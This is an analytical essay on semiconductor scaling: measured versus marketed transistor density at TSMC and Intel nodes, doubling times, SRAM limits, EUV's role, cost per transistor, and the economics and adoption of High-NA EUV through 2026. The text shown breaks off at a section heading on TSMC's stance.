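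TSMC (2026) announced A13 and A12 in April 2026. A13 is A14 with every dimension about 3 percent smaller, which saves 6 percent of the area. A16 and A12 are for AI and data-centre chips. A16 is based on N2P, a slightly faster N2, and A12 is based on A14. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), A16 will be ready in 2026, but TSMC expects volume production to begin in 2027 because the timing depends on customers' products.

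### Marketed and measured density

TSMC's figure of 1.84 for N5 overstates how many more transistors fit on a chip. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* checked the figure against electron microscope images of an Apple processor, using a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel promoted.

Logic circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that designers arrange in rows. A cell's height is the height of its row, and its width is a whole number of gate pitches. The formula takes a weighted average of a small cell with 4 transistors and a large one with 32. In most processes since N7 the small cell is 3 gate pitches wide and the large one 19, so

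density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height).

N5 has a gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm, which gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre. In N7, both cells in the density formula are one gate pitch wider, so the formula's numerator is lower, at 1.24. With a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, N7 has 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre. N5 is 1.52 times as dense.

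TSMC had instead laid out the same processor core in both processes and compared the areas. This method captures improvements in wiring that the formula misses. But designers can make a core smaller by accepting a lower speed, so the ratio depends on which two versions a company chooses to compare. Real chips support the lower figure. Analysts had assumed that N5 could hold 171 million transistors per square millimetre, but Apple's first N5 processor had 11.8 billion in about 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre.

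AI chips are even less dense, because they use taller cells that switch faster. Angstronomics calculated 92 million transistors per square millimetre for N5's faster cells and found that this was close to the average for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of its time. That is barely more than the density of N7's most compact cells.

WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculates a density of 215.6 million transistors per square millimetre for N3E's densest cells. This is 1.56 times the density of N5, close to the 1.6 times that TSMC claimed.

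Estimates published before a process reaches the market need more caution. In early 2025 TechInsights put N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimeter and Intel's 18A at 238 million, according to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025). TSMC's own figure, a 1.2-fold density gain over N3E, would give N2 about 259 million. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm for 18A, which give 184 million.

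### Doubling times

If density grows by a factor g in t years, it doubles every t / log₂ g years. N5 followed N7 by two years, so the measured 1.52-fold gain gives a doubling time of 2 / 0.60 = 3.3 years.

| Step | Years | Growth in logic density | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to N7 | 2.8 | 3.0 to 3.3 (stated) | 1.6 to 1.8 years |
| N7 to N5 | 2.0 | 1.84 (stated) | 2.3 years |
| N7 to N5 | 2.0 | 1.52 (measured) | 3.3 years |
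| N5 to N3E | 3.5 | 1.56 (calculated) | 5.5 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2.0 | 1.20 (stated) | 7.6 years |
| N2 to A14 | about 2.5 | 1.23 (planned) | 8.4 years |

The first row overstates how fast density grew before EUV. Its period starts at the 16 nm process, which introduced a new kind of transistor but was only slightly denser than the process before it, so the row leaves out a step with almost no gain in density. Adding one year for that step would lengthen the doubling time to between 2.2 and 2.4 years.

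The row for N3E somewhat understates TSMC's progress. The original N3 was denser and came a year earlier, and TSMC's stated density gain for it implies a doubling time of 3.5 years. But N3 was expensive to make, and Shilov reports that many analysts expected Apple to be almost the only customer for it.

The doubling time in the last row ranges from 7 to 10 years, depending on when in 2028 A14 arrives. For a whole chip with memory and analog circuits, TSMC's density gains are 1.15x for N2 and 1.2x for A14, and both imply a doubling about every ten years.

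Intel's density gains slowed similarly. The formula gives 100 million transistors per square millimetre for the densest cells of its delayed 10 nm process. 18A, which came about six years later, is 1.84 times as dense, which is equivalent to doubling every seven years. Samsung claimed only a 1.33-fold increase in density from 7 nm to 5 nm. Angstronomics calculated that a later version of Samsung's 5 nm process almost matched N5's density, but it arrived 16 months after N5 and its reported yields were low.

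### Which dimensions shrank

The density formula also makes it possible to split TSMC's gains by cause. The factors in each row multiply to the total.

| Step | Smaller gate pitch | Shorter cells | Narrower gaps between cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| N5 to N3E | 1.06 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| N7 to N3E | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 2.37 |

Gate pitch shrank only from 57 to 48 nm. Each pitch has to hold a gate, a metal contact and insulating spacers, and none of these can get much smaller without harming the transistor. A standard EUV machine can print lines 26 nm apart in one exposure, so finer printing alone would not bring the gates closer together.

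Shorter cells contributed the most to the increase in density, and EUV helped make them shorter. Several of a chip's finest wires run across each cell, so the cell's height depends largely on how closely those wires can be spaced. Their pitch fell from 40 nm in N7 to 28 nm in N5 and 23 nm in N3E, a factor of 1.74, while cell height fell by a similar factor of 1.68. Printing a 23 nm pitch in one EUV exposure would require a k₁ of 0.28, close to the minimum of 0.25, so chipmakers have already used most of the room for finer wires that EUV gained over older light sources.

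The third factor was closer spacing between cells, which involved no finer printing. N7 separated neighbouring cells with two unused gates, while later processes need only one. N6, which uses EUV, has the same gate pitch and cell height as N7, and its 18 percent gain in density comes entirely from this closer spacing. SMIC's newest process also needs only one unused gate between cells, and it does not use EUV.

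### Redesigning cells and transistors

Narrowing the gap between cells is an example of design-technology co-optimisation, in which engineers tune the circuit layout and the manufacturing process together. It can add as much density as a new generation of lithography. Intel's first EUV process, Intel 4, fits 123 million transistors per square millimetre using fast cells, compared with 92 million for the same kind of cell on N5, even though Intel 4 has wider wire spacing and fewer EUV layers. Angstronomics attributes much of the difference to a smaller gap between the two types of transistor in each cell.

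Fin transistors offered another way to shorten cells. The channel of a fin transistor is a thin upright ridge of silicon with the gate on three sides. This controls the current better than a gate on top of a flat channel and reduces leakage. Most transistors need more current than one fin can carry, so designers put several side by side. As fins improved, designers could use fewer of them and make the cell shorter, though this can't continue once only one fin is left. N3E lets designers alternate taller and shorter rows, using more fins only where speed matters.

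Nanosheet transistors, which TSMC introduced with N2 and Intel with 18A, replace the fins with a stack of horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, so engineers also call the design gate-all-around. Designers can choose the width of the sheets freely, whereas they can widen a fin-based transistor only by adding whole fins. The main benefits are higher speed and lower energy use. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that N2 runs 10 to 15 percent faster than N3E at the same power, or uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed.

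Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the underside of the wafer. On older chips, power passes down through 15 or more layers of wiring that also carries signals. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) explains that the underside may need fewer than five layers, with much thicker wires, which can cut the power lost to resistance roughly tenfold. Cells can also be shorter without the wide supply rails along their edges.

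Intel used this freedom to space its finest wires farther apart. From Intel 3 to 18A, their pitch increased from 30 to 32 nm (and is 36 nm in its latest processors), while the height of its densest cells fell from 210 to 160 nm. With gate pitch unchanged, density rose 31 percent.

TSMC's A16 connects power directly to the bottom of each transistor. This connection is harder to make but could in theory shorten cells by about 25 percent. TSMC has taken only part of that gain to keep designs compatible with N2. It promises up to 10 percent more density, 8 to 10 percent more speed and 15 to 20 percent less power than N2P. Patel and Koch estimate that A16 needs up to 20 percent more layers.

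Energy savings have held up much better than density gains. TSMC stated that power use at the same speed fell 30 percent from N7 to N5, 34 percent from N5 to N3E, and 25 to 30 percent from N3E to N2. For A14 it originally promised up to 30 percent less than N2, and Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reports a more recent figure of 23 percent less than the improved N2P. Chips can also become more efficient without shrinking. Intel's 18A-P accepts the same designs as 18A but uses over 18 percent less energy for the same work, or runs 9 percent faster, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). An AI developer limited by electricity rather than chip area has therefore lost less to the slowdown than one would expect from the density figures.

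### Why memory shrinks more slowly than logic

TSMC's densest SRAM cell was 0.021 square micrometres in N5 and is still 0.021 in N2, five years later. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports the same size for Intel's 18A.

The methods that made logic cells shorter do little to shrink memory cells. Patel and Koch point out that dense memory cells have used single-fin transistors since Intel's 22 nm process, so designers had no fins left to remove. Engineers had also already optimised the wiring inside the cell, because a chip repeats the cell many millions of times. The metal contacts have to stay large enough to carry current and far enough apart to avoid short circuits. Backside power can even make memory cells significantly larger, as Intel found when it put its power connections inside the cell.

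N2 still stores about 11 percent more bits per square millimetre than N3E, because it needs fewer supporting circuits. Many cells share one wire for reading, and the cells not being read each leak a little current onto it. If too many share the wire, their leakage hides the signal from the cell being read. N2's nanosheet transistors leak less relative to the current they carry, which allowed TSMC to connect 512 cells to a wire instead of 256.

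TSMC plans a larger increase in memory density with A14. Hardwareluxx reports a gain of 28 percent, to about 48 megabits per square millimetre, after gains of 6 percent from N5 to N3E and 11 percent from N3E to N2. The three gains together would raise memory density by about half between 2020 and 2028, a doubling time of more than 13 years. Logic density would grow 2.3-fold over the same period.

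The effect on a chip depends on how much of it is memory. Suppose logic takes up half the area, memory 30 percent and analog circuits 20 percent. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and the rest doesn't shrink, the new area is

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81

of the old one. A 60 percent gain in logic density makes the whole chip only 19 percent smaller. The share of memory also grows with each such step, which makes the next gain in logic worth less.

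WikiChip Fuse estimated how much area SRAM would take up on a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. The share was 17.6 percent at 16 nm, 22.5 percent on N5 and nearly 30 percent on N3. AI chips that devote most of their area to SRAM benefit least from the newer processes. One way around the problem is to put memory on a separate piece of silicon, as AMD has done since 2022 by bonding an extra memory chip on top of some of its processors. This adds memory without enlarging the processor underneath, but it doesn't make the memory cells smaller.

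### What EUV contributed

EUV did not restore the old rate of density growth. Measured density had a doubling time of 4.4 years from N7 to N3E, even as the number of EUV layers rose from none to about 19. A return to the old rate had seemed possible in 2020, when WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* calculated that TSMC was doubling density every two years from 16 nm to N5, faster than the historical trend. But that calculation used the stated 1.84-fold gain for N5 rather than a measured one, and most of the growth came from the steps before EUV.

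The evidence that EUV simplified manufacturing is much stronger. TSMC published a chart comparing the number of masks in N5 with the number it would have needed without EUV. WikiChip Fuse read the chart as showing 81 masks with EUV and 115 without, compared with 87 for N7. SemiWiki assumed a lower starting point and put N5 at only 70, so the absolute numbers are uncertain, but on TSMC's chart the version without EUV needs about 40 percent more masks. TSMC was promoting its own process, but the saving is plausible. TSMC said each EUV layer replaces three or four older ones, which saves two or three masks. At that rate, saving 34 masks takes between 11 and 17 EUV layers, which fits the estimate of 15.

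At 1 to 1.5 days per mask, the 34 extra masks would have added five to seven weeks to the production of every wafer and created more chances for defects. N5 without EUV looks possible but unattractive. N3E would have been much harder, because replacing its 19 EUV layers at the same ratio would have added 38 to 57 masks.

EUV seems to have prevented a much sharper slowdown in density growth, rather than an immediate halt. As a pessimistic case, suppose TSMC had kept N7's wires and cell height and gained only from the smaller gate pitch and the narrower gaps between cells. Density would have doubled only every 11 years, rising by a factor of 1.19 × 1.19 = 1.41 by late 2023, to about 128 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 216 million. Chipmakers would probably have done better than this, since SMIC has printed finer wires than N7's without EUV, but none has come close to N3E's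 density that way.

EUV's contribution was also largest in its first few years. The original N3 needed more than one EUV exposure for some layers, which brought back the problem that EUV had solved at 7 nm. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that TSMC gave up some density in N3E to save money by returning some of these layers to single exposures. Since then, nanosheets, backside power and better layouts have supplied much of the improvement, and TSMC plans to reach A13 and A12 with the same 0.33 NA optics. EUV barely shrank gate contacts and memory cells, so a forecaster who expects better lithography to bring back two-year doublings would have to explain how it will shrink them.

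## The cost of a transistor and the rising price of lithography

Moore's original claim was about cost, and for decades components kept getting cheaper. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2017) calculates that if each new node halves the area of a transistor and a square centimetre of finished silicon costs the same, the cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year with a new node every three years, and by almost 30 percent a year with one every two years. Since about 2012 the cost per transistor has fallen much more slowly, and at the newest nodes it may be rising.

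### Two nodes compared

The cost of a working transistor follows from an identity:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (transistors per wafer × yield).

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. TSMC's N3E process fits 215.6 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a fully covered wafer would hold 15.2 trillion. Design & Reuse puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000, so a billion transistors would cost $1.31 if every chip worked.

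N2 offers up to 1.2 times the density, or 18.3 trillion transistors per wafer, but reports of the wafer price differ. Design & Reuse expected $30,000 or more. At $30,000, a billion transistors cost $1.64, an increase of 25 percent. PhoneArena reported a price of $22,000 to $24,000. At $22,000 transistors get 8 percent cheaper, and at $24,000 their cost does not change.

The density gain is uncertain too. TSMC gives 1.15 for a whole chip, while the early TechInsights estimate implies 1.45. With equal yields, the cost per transistor changes as follows:

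| Density gain, N3E to N2 | Wafer at $22,000 | Wafer at $24,000 | Wafer at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | −4% | +4% | +30% |
| 1.20 | −8% | 0% | +25% |
| 1.45 | −24% | −17% | +3% |

A difference in yield can outweigh most of these changes. If 80 percent of chips work on N3E but only 65 percent on N2, each working transistor on N2 costs 23 percent more than the table implies.

The same calculation works for older nodes. The table below uses wafer prices estimated by Live in the Future, except for N2, where it gives the range of reported prices. The densities for the two oldest nodes also come from Live in the Future, and the others are measured or calculated.

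| Node | Year | Wafer price | Million transistors per mm² | Cost per billion, before yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | $4,600 | 28.9 | $2.25 |
| N7 | 2018 | $10,000 | 90.6 | $1.56 |
| N5 | 2020 | $16,000 | 137.6 | $1.65 |
| N3E | 2023 | $20,000 | 215.6 | $1.31 |
| N2 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 259 | $1.20–1.64 |

Live in the Future estimates that a billion transistors cost $11.30 on 90 nm chips in 2004. By that estimate, the cost fell about 18 percent a year until 28 nm, and about 6 percent a year from 28 nm to N3E. Live in the Future also estimates that the cost fell at every node until 3 nm, but it assumes that N5 fits 171 million transistors per square millimetre. At the measured density, the cost rose slightly from N7 to N5.

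### The dispute over 28 nm

Or-Bach (2014) argued that 28 nm would be the last node of Moore's law, because later transistors would be smaller but not cheaper. Yields at 28 nm were already so good that the best-value chip on that node could not get much larger, and the next nodes were not expected to lower the cost per transistor significantly. Memory and analog circuits also shrank less than logic, so most complete chips would cost more on a newer node. McKinsey's *Moore's law* likewise warned that cost reductions were flattening below 28 nm.

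At the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting, Milind Shah of Google said that transistor cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". The account in Semiconductor Digest is by Or-Bach, whose company develops three-dimensional chips as an alternative to further shrinking. But Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's chart similarly, with costs flat or even rising after 28 nm.

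Chip buyers had complained about manufacturing costs for years. Flamm reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all said publicly that their costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and made graphics chips at 28 nm from 2011 until 2016. A Samsung marketing director said that transistors cost more at 14 nm than before.

Intel, however, reported that its transistors were still getting cheaper. Holt (2016), who headed Intel's manufacturing, wrote in *Moore's Law* that the cost of silicon per unit of area was rising at an accelerating rate, but that density was rising fast enough to make up for it. In figures Intel showed investors in 2015, the cost per unit of area rose 29 percent from 22 nm to 14 nm, but the area per transistor roughly halved, so each transistor became 38 percent cheaper.

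Flamm found these figures hard to reconcile with others that Intel had published in 2012. In the 2012 figures, the cost of a transistor fell ninefold between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, and the decline was slowing. In the 2015 figures, it fell less than fourfold over the same nodes, and the decline then sped up. Flamm thinks Intel probably switched from counting the transistors on its chips to using a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space that wiring takes up in real layouts. If so, Intel's figures are weak evidence about the chips it sold.

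Prices also point to a slowdown. Two Korean indexes for DRAM, the main memory of computers, fell by 31 and 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then hardly changed until late 2016. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s but only 3 percent a year from late 2011 to early 2015. Flamm built his own index for Intel's desktop processors, adjusted for features such as speed and memory, and found a similar decline of just under 3 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

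These prices are an imperfect guide to production costs. Intel dominated the microprocessor market and could have kept the savings from cheaper transistors instead of lowering prices. The DRAM indexes are better evidence of a general slowdown because several companies competed in that market, but memory chips are made with different processes from logic chips.

### Why the estimates disagree

Flamm attributes much of the dispute to differences in how many chips companies make. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, which cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the 14 nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer, on top of processing costs of roughly $6,000 to $10,000. Spread over 100,000 wafers, they add less than $200. Design costs more than the masks. Flamm cites an estimate of $270 million for an advanced chip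 at 16 or 14 nm, which is $54,000 per wafer for the smaller run and $2,700 for the larger one. Intel, which sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, could therefore save money by moving to a node that made chips more expensive for a smaller company.

The size of the chip and the age of the process matter as well. Suppose defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip:

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 100 mm² phone chip | Yield of an 800 mm² AI chip |
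|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (mature process) | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 (new process) | 82% | 20% |

On the mature process, each working transistor costs twice as much on the AI chip as on the phone chip. Moving to the new process raises the phone chip's cost per transistor by 10 percent and more than doubles the AI chip's. Switching off faulty cores reduces the difference, but a node can still lower the cost per transistor for phone chips a year or two before it does for AI chips.

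On N5, AI chips use faster cells with 92 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a billion transistors cost $2.46 before accounting for yield, only 11 percent less than the 28 nm figure. Shah's flat line is therefore plausible for large, fast chips, even though the cost of the densest logic kept falling.

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost of a large AI chip at about $5.40 per billion transistors on N5. The cost stays nearly flat through N3E, then rises to roughly $11 on A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. The N5 figure looks reasonable, since at the wafer price and density used above it implies that about 46 percent of the wafer's area ends up in working chips.

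The doubling by A16 is harder to explain. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports that TSMC may charge up to $45,000 for an A16 wafer. Even at that price, the cost per transistor before accounting for yield would be only about 40 percent higher than on N5, so Bajarin must be assuming much worse yields or a smaller gain in density on AI chips. He names yield as one of the clearest causes. He also estimates that the equipment and buildings to process 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16, an increase of 75 to 88 percent. Logic density rose 88 percent from N5 to N2, so capital costs alone would have left the cost of a logic transistor about the same or slightly lower.

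Wafer prices include TSMC's large profit. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives a gross margin of 66.4 percent for the third quarter of 2026, so production costs were about a third of revenue. If a chipmaker's margin rises from 50 to 66 percent while its production costs stay the same, its prices go up by about half. That would account for the whole reported jump from $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer. AI developers pay the higher price whatever its cause, but an increase caused by strong demand could reverse if competitors catch up, while one caused by extra processing steps probably would not.

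### From $12,000 to $220 million

Moore worried about the rising price of lithography machines, which cost $12,000 in 1968 and were expected to cost $12 million by about 1997, a doubling every 2.9 years. At that rate, a machine would cost $12 billion in 2026. Simon-Kucher, a consultancy, says a standard EUV machine now costs about $220 million or more, which implies that the price has doubled about every seven years since 1997. High-NA EUV machines, which have an NA of 0.55, cost around $380 million.

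Transistors got cheaper before 1997 even though tool prices rose a thousandfold. Wafer area grew 16-fold, and lines shrank from 10 µm to 0.25 µm, which allows 1,600 times as many components in the same area. A wafer could therefore hold 25,600 times as many components, so the machine cost per component of each exposure fell about 25-fold.

The purchase price of EUV machines is also a smaller part of a wafer's cost than it might seem. A $220 million machine that runs 80 percent of the time for five years, at 100 wafers an hour, would make 3.5 million exposures at $63 each. The roughly 19 EUV layers of N3E would then cost about $1,200 per wafer, or 6 percent of a $20,000 price. If TSMC earns its average margin on N3E, that is 18 percent of the production cost. This estimate excludes masks, resist, maintenance and electricity, but each EUV layer also replaces several older steps.

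A more important change was that wafers stopped getting larger after the move to 300 mm around 2002. Their growth had helped hold down the cost of silicon. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node, but they never came. By Intel's figures, its processing cost per square millimetre rose 2.5-fold between the 130 nm and 14 nm nodes, before EUV entered production.

### Moore's financial limit

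In 1995 Moore warned that finance would come to control the pace of progress. Plants that processed 5,000 wafers a week already cost more than $2 billion, and he expected construction of the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. Capital costs were rising far faster than revenue, and chipmakers had little room left to compensate with better yields or busier machines. Revenue could not catch up for long either, because chip sales were already on track to reach 10 percent of world output by about 2025. Moore said he would be surprised if they went much above 1 percent, because even the car industry had never come close to 1 percent.

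WSTS, the chip industry's statistics organisation, forecast in December that chip sales would reach $1.80 trillion in 2026, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). The International Monetary Fund projects world output of $123.6 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. Chip sales would then be about 1.5 percent of world output, roughly a seventh of what the old trend implied. Moore was right that growth would slow, and his guess of about 1 percent was much closer than the extrapolation.

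The share passed 1 percent only in 2026. Sales in 2025 were $796 billion, less than two-thirds of a percent of the 2026 output figure, and memory chips account for 79 percent of the increase since then. WSTS attributes the jump in memory revenue partly to higher prices, so it does not imply an equal rise in the number of chips made. Logic sales are expected to grow 55 percent, to $464 billion.

Capital costs rose more slowly than Moore feared. The $3 billion plant he expected for 1998 would have cost $600,000 per wafer of weekly capacity. Bajarin's figure for N5 is about $1.4 million, but N5 uses 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the 200 mm wafers of 1995. Per unit of silicon area, N5 capacity therefore costs about as much as Moore expected, even before adjusting for inflation. N2 capacity costs nearly twice as much. Much of the rise in the price of a factory came from building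 larger factories.

Equipment spending has not grown faster than chip revenue recently either. In July the industry association SEMI (2026) forecast equipment sales of $165.9 billion for 2026, up 23 percent from 2025. That would be 9 percent of chip sales, down from 17 percent in 2025. The forecast may be too low, since SEMI later reported that third-quarter equipment sales were 45 percent higher than a year earlier. But chip revenue has grown even faster.

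By Simon-Kucher's count, rising costs have cut the number of chipmakers at the leading edge from a dozen in 2000 to six in 2010 and three in 2026. The remaining three can keep investing because AI developers will pay more for each transistor if the finished chip does enough work per watt and per dollar. Bajarin thinks that without this demand, rising costs would have slowed progress at the leading edge much more. The pace of shrinking now depends more on AI spending than it did when each new node made transistors cheaper for everyone.

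## High-NA EUV and the limits of further shrinking

High-NA EUV machines use the same 13.5 nm light as standard EUV machines but have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55 instead of 0.33. One exposure can print lines about 8 nm wide, compared with 13 nm on a standard machine. The machines cost around $400 million each, about twice as much as standard ones, and several cheaper exposures can often produce the same pattern. Intel now uses High-NA for a few layers, while TSMC plans to keep raising density without it until 2030.

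### A wider cone of light

With the k₁ of 0.325 that Bilski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *High-NA EUV imaging*, assume, the resolution formula gives

half-pitch = 0.325 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 8.0 nm.

A standard machine cannot match this in one exposure even at the floor of k₁ = 0.25, where its half-pitch is 10.2 nm.

The wider cone also makes the image sharper. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page reports 40 percent more contrast. In the formula that Bilski and colleagues use, random variation in the size of a feature is proportional to 1 / (contrast × √dose), so 40 percent more contrast would keep the variation the same with about half the dose of light. imec's *High NA EUV lithography* reports using about 60 percent less light for holes 29 nm apart.

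A higher NA makes the depth of focus shallower, since λ/NA² falls from 124 nm to 45 nm. The resist has to be thinner than the depth of focus, and Chen's *High-NA Hard Sell* puts that depth below 30 nm. He argues that such a thin film absorbs too few photons and will have more random defects. Metal-oxide resists partly address this, because they withstand etching well enough to work as thin films. With one of them, imec printed lines at a pitch of 16 nm in 2024, and in 2025 it made metal lines at pitches of 18 and 20 nm. These results show that thin films can work, but not how many defects a factory would get. Imec still lists focus and random defects as unsolved problems.

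### Half the exposure field

An EUV mask is a mirror, so light has to strike it at an angle for the reflected beam to clear the incoming one. A larger NA widens both beams, so they would overlap at the same angle. Tilting the light further would separate them, but the mask's layers reflect poorly at such angles.

A larger reduction avoids this, because the NA at the mask equals the NA at the wafer divided by the reduction. Standard machines shrink the pattern fourfold, which gives 0.33 / 4 = 0.083 at the mask. High-NA machines would have 0.138 at the mask with the same reduction, but only 0.069 with an eightfold one. But an eightfold reduction in both directions would shrink the exposure field to a quarter of its size. Van Schoot (2017) warned in *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond* that this could cut output below 100 wafers an hour.

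The beams need to separate in only one direction, so ASML and Zeiss built anamorphic optics, which shrink the pattern eightfold in that direction and fourfold in the other. A mask area of 104 by 132 mm therefore prints a field of 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², half the standard 858 mm².

High-NA's smaller exposure field hardly matters for a phone chip of 140 square millimetres, but the largest AI chips measure about 800. A chipmaker has to print such a chip in two halves and stitch them together, or build the processor from several smaller chips. Intel aligned High-NA layers with standard ones to within 0.6 nm and said that stitching carried no penalty. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, doubt that chip designers will readily accept a seam, and expect special design rules around it. Stitching also slows the current High-NA machine from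 175 wafers an hour to 135, according to Tom's Hardware.

A mask measuring 6 by 12 inches, twice the usual size, would restore the full field. ASML's technology chief expects the larger mask to raise productivity by 40 percent, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). But the industry has used 6-inch masks since the 1980s, and every machine that makes, cleans or moves masks would have to change. ASML (2026) and TSMC are aiming for a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033. Patel and Koch compare the change to a switch in wafer size. The last attempt at such a switch, to 450 mm wafers, failed despite support from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which all support the larger mask too.

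### One expensive exposure or several cheap ones

Patel and Koch report that IBM presented data in 2025 putting the cost of one High-NA exposure at about 2.5 times that of a standard one. The machines' prices and rated speeds give the same ratio. A $400 million machine that exposes 175 wafers an hour costs 2.5 times as much per wafer as a $200 million machine that exposes 220, if both last equally long. One High-NA exposure therefore costs more than two standard exposures but less than three.

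Multi-patterning also needs extra deposition and etching. IBM estimated that a layer built with four standard masks costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as one High-NA pass, including these steps. If the cost is proportional to the number of masks, the comparison looks like this:

| Standard masks replaced | Cost relative to one High-NA pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 to 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 to 2.1 |

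High-NA is less likely to save money on large AI chips. At the stitching speed of 135 wafers an hour, the machine cost of a High-NA layer rises to that of about 3.3 standard exposures, so replacing three standard exposures saves money only if the other steps it eliminates cost more than the difference.

In *ASML Dilemma*, Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) had already calculated that standard double patterning would remain cheaper than High-NA until about 2030. Their argument depends on dose, which has to rise steeply as features get smaller. When two masks share a layer, each prints a looser pattern with much less light, so the scanner can run as fast as its moving parts allow. A High-NA machine that prints the whole pattern at once has to slow down to deliver enough light. Imec's measured 60 percent saving doesn't refute this, because it comes from comparing both machines on holes with the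 same spacing.

ASML and Intel disagree with the model. According to Bits&Chips (2024), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replied that it gave too little weight to the value of simpler processing. Mark Phillips of Intel said that High-NA was cheaper than double patterning for the smallest features if a chipmaker had designed its process around the machine (van Gerven, in *Intel speaks out on high-NA cost concerns*). ASML sells the machines and Intel had already bought some, so neither is neutral. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML claimed a cost advantage over double patterning in 2020 but from 2021 spoke only of lower complexity.

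The two sides largely agree about layers that need three or more masks. Intel cut one metal layer from three exposures to one. That layer had taken more than 40 process steps and, judging by IBM's comparison, now takes about half as many. But Patel and Koch expect only a few of the roughly 100 layers in Intel's 14A process to need three or more masks, so even a large saving on each would reduce the cost of a wafer only slightly.

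### Adoption by late 2026

| Company | Use | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | selected layers of 18A | 2026 |
| Intel | 14A | 2028 |
| Samsung | DRAM | by 2028 |
| SK Hynix | DRAM | 2028 |
| TSMC | node not named | from 2030 |
| Micron | machines ordered | no date |

In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was shipping laptop processors with some layers printed by High-NA machines. Yields matched those of standard EUV. By September Intel had processed more than a million wafers, according to ASML (2026), but this total includes wafers for machine tests and research as well as products. A single machine running continuously at 175 wafers an hour could expose a million in eight months.

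Intel's 18A process does not need High-NA, because its finest wires have a pitch of 32 to 36 nm and a standard EUV machine can print a pitch of 26 nm. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, explains that Intel wanted to learn how to run the High-NA machines on a process that did not depend on them. Intel has qualified the same layers on both kinds of machine, so a problem with High-NA would not stop production. *Intel confirms high-NA EUV deployment for 14A node* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Intel has also promised customers a standard-EUV version of 14A that requires no change to their designs.

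High-NA reached production faster than standard EUV had. Intel received the first High-NA machine in December 2023 and shipped chips about two and a half years later. Samsung began production with standard EUV five years after the first production system shipped in 2013. ASML was improving a technology that already worked, and the light source explains much of the difference. Patel and Koch report that the first High-NA system started at 110 percent of its target power, compared with 15 percent for an early standard model.

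Memory makers can adopt High-NA more easily because their chips are small enough to fit in half a field, according to ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, in The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Samsung has also changed its mind in making its plans, since one of its memory engineers had earlier worried about the cost and suggested double patterning instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung rep says High-NA EUV is good for logic fabrication*.

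### TSMC's refusal

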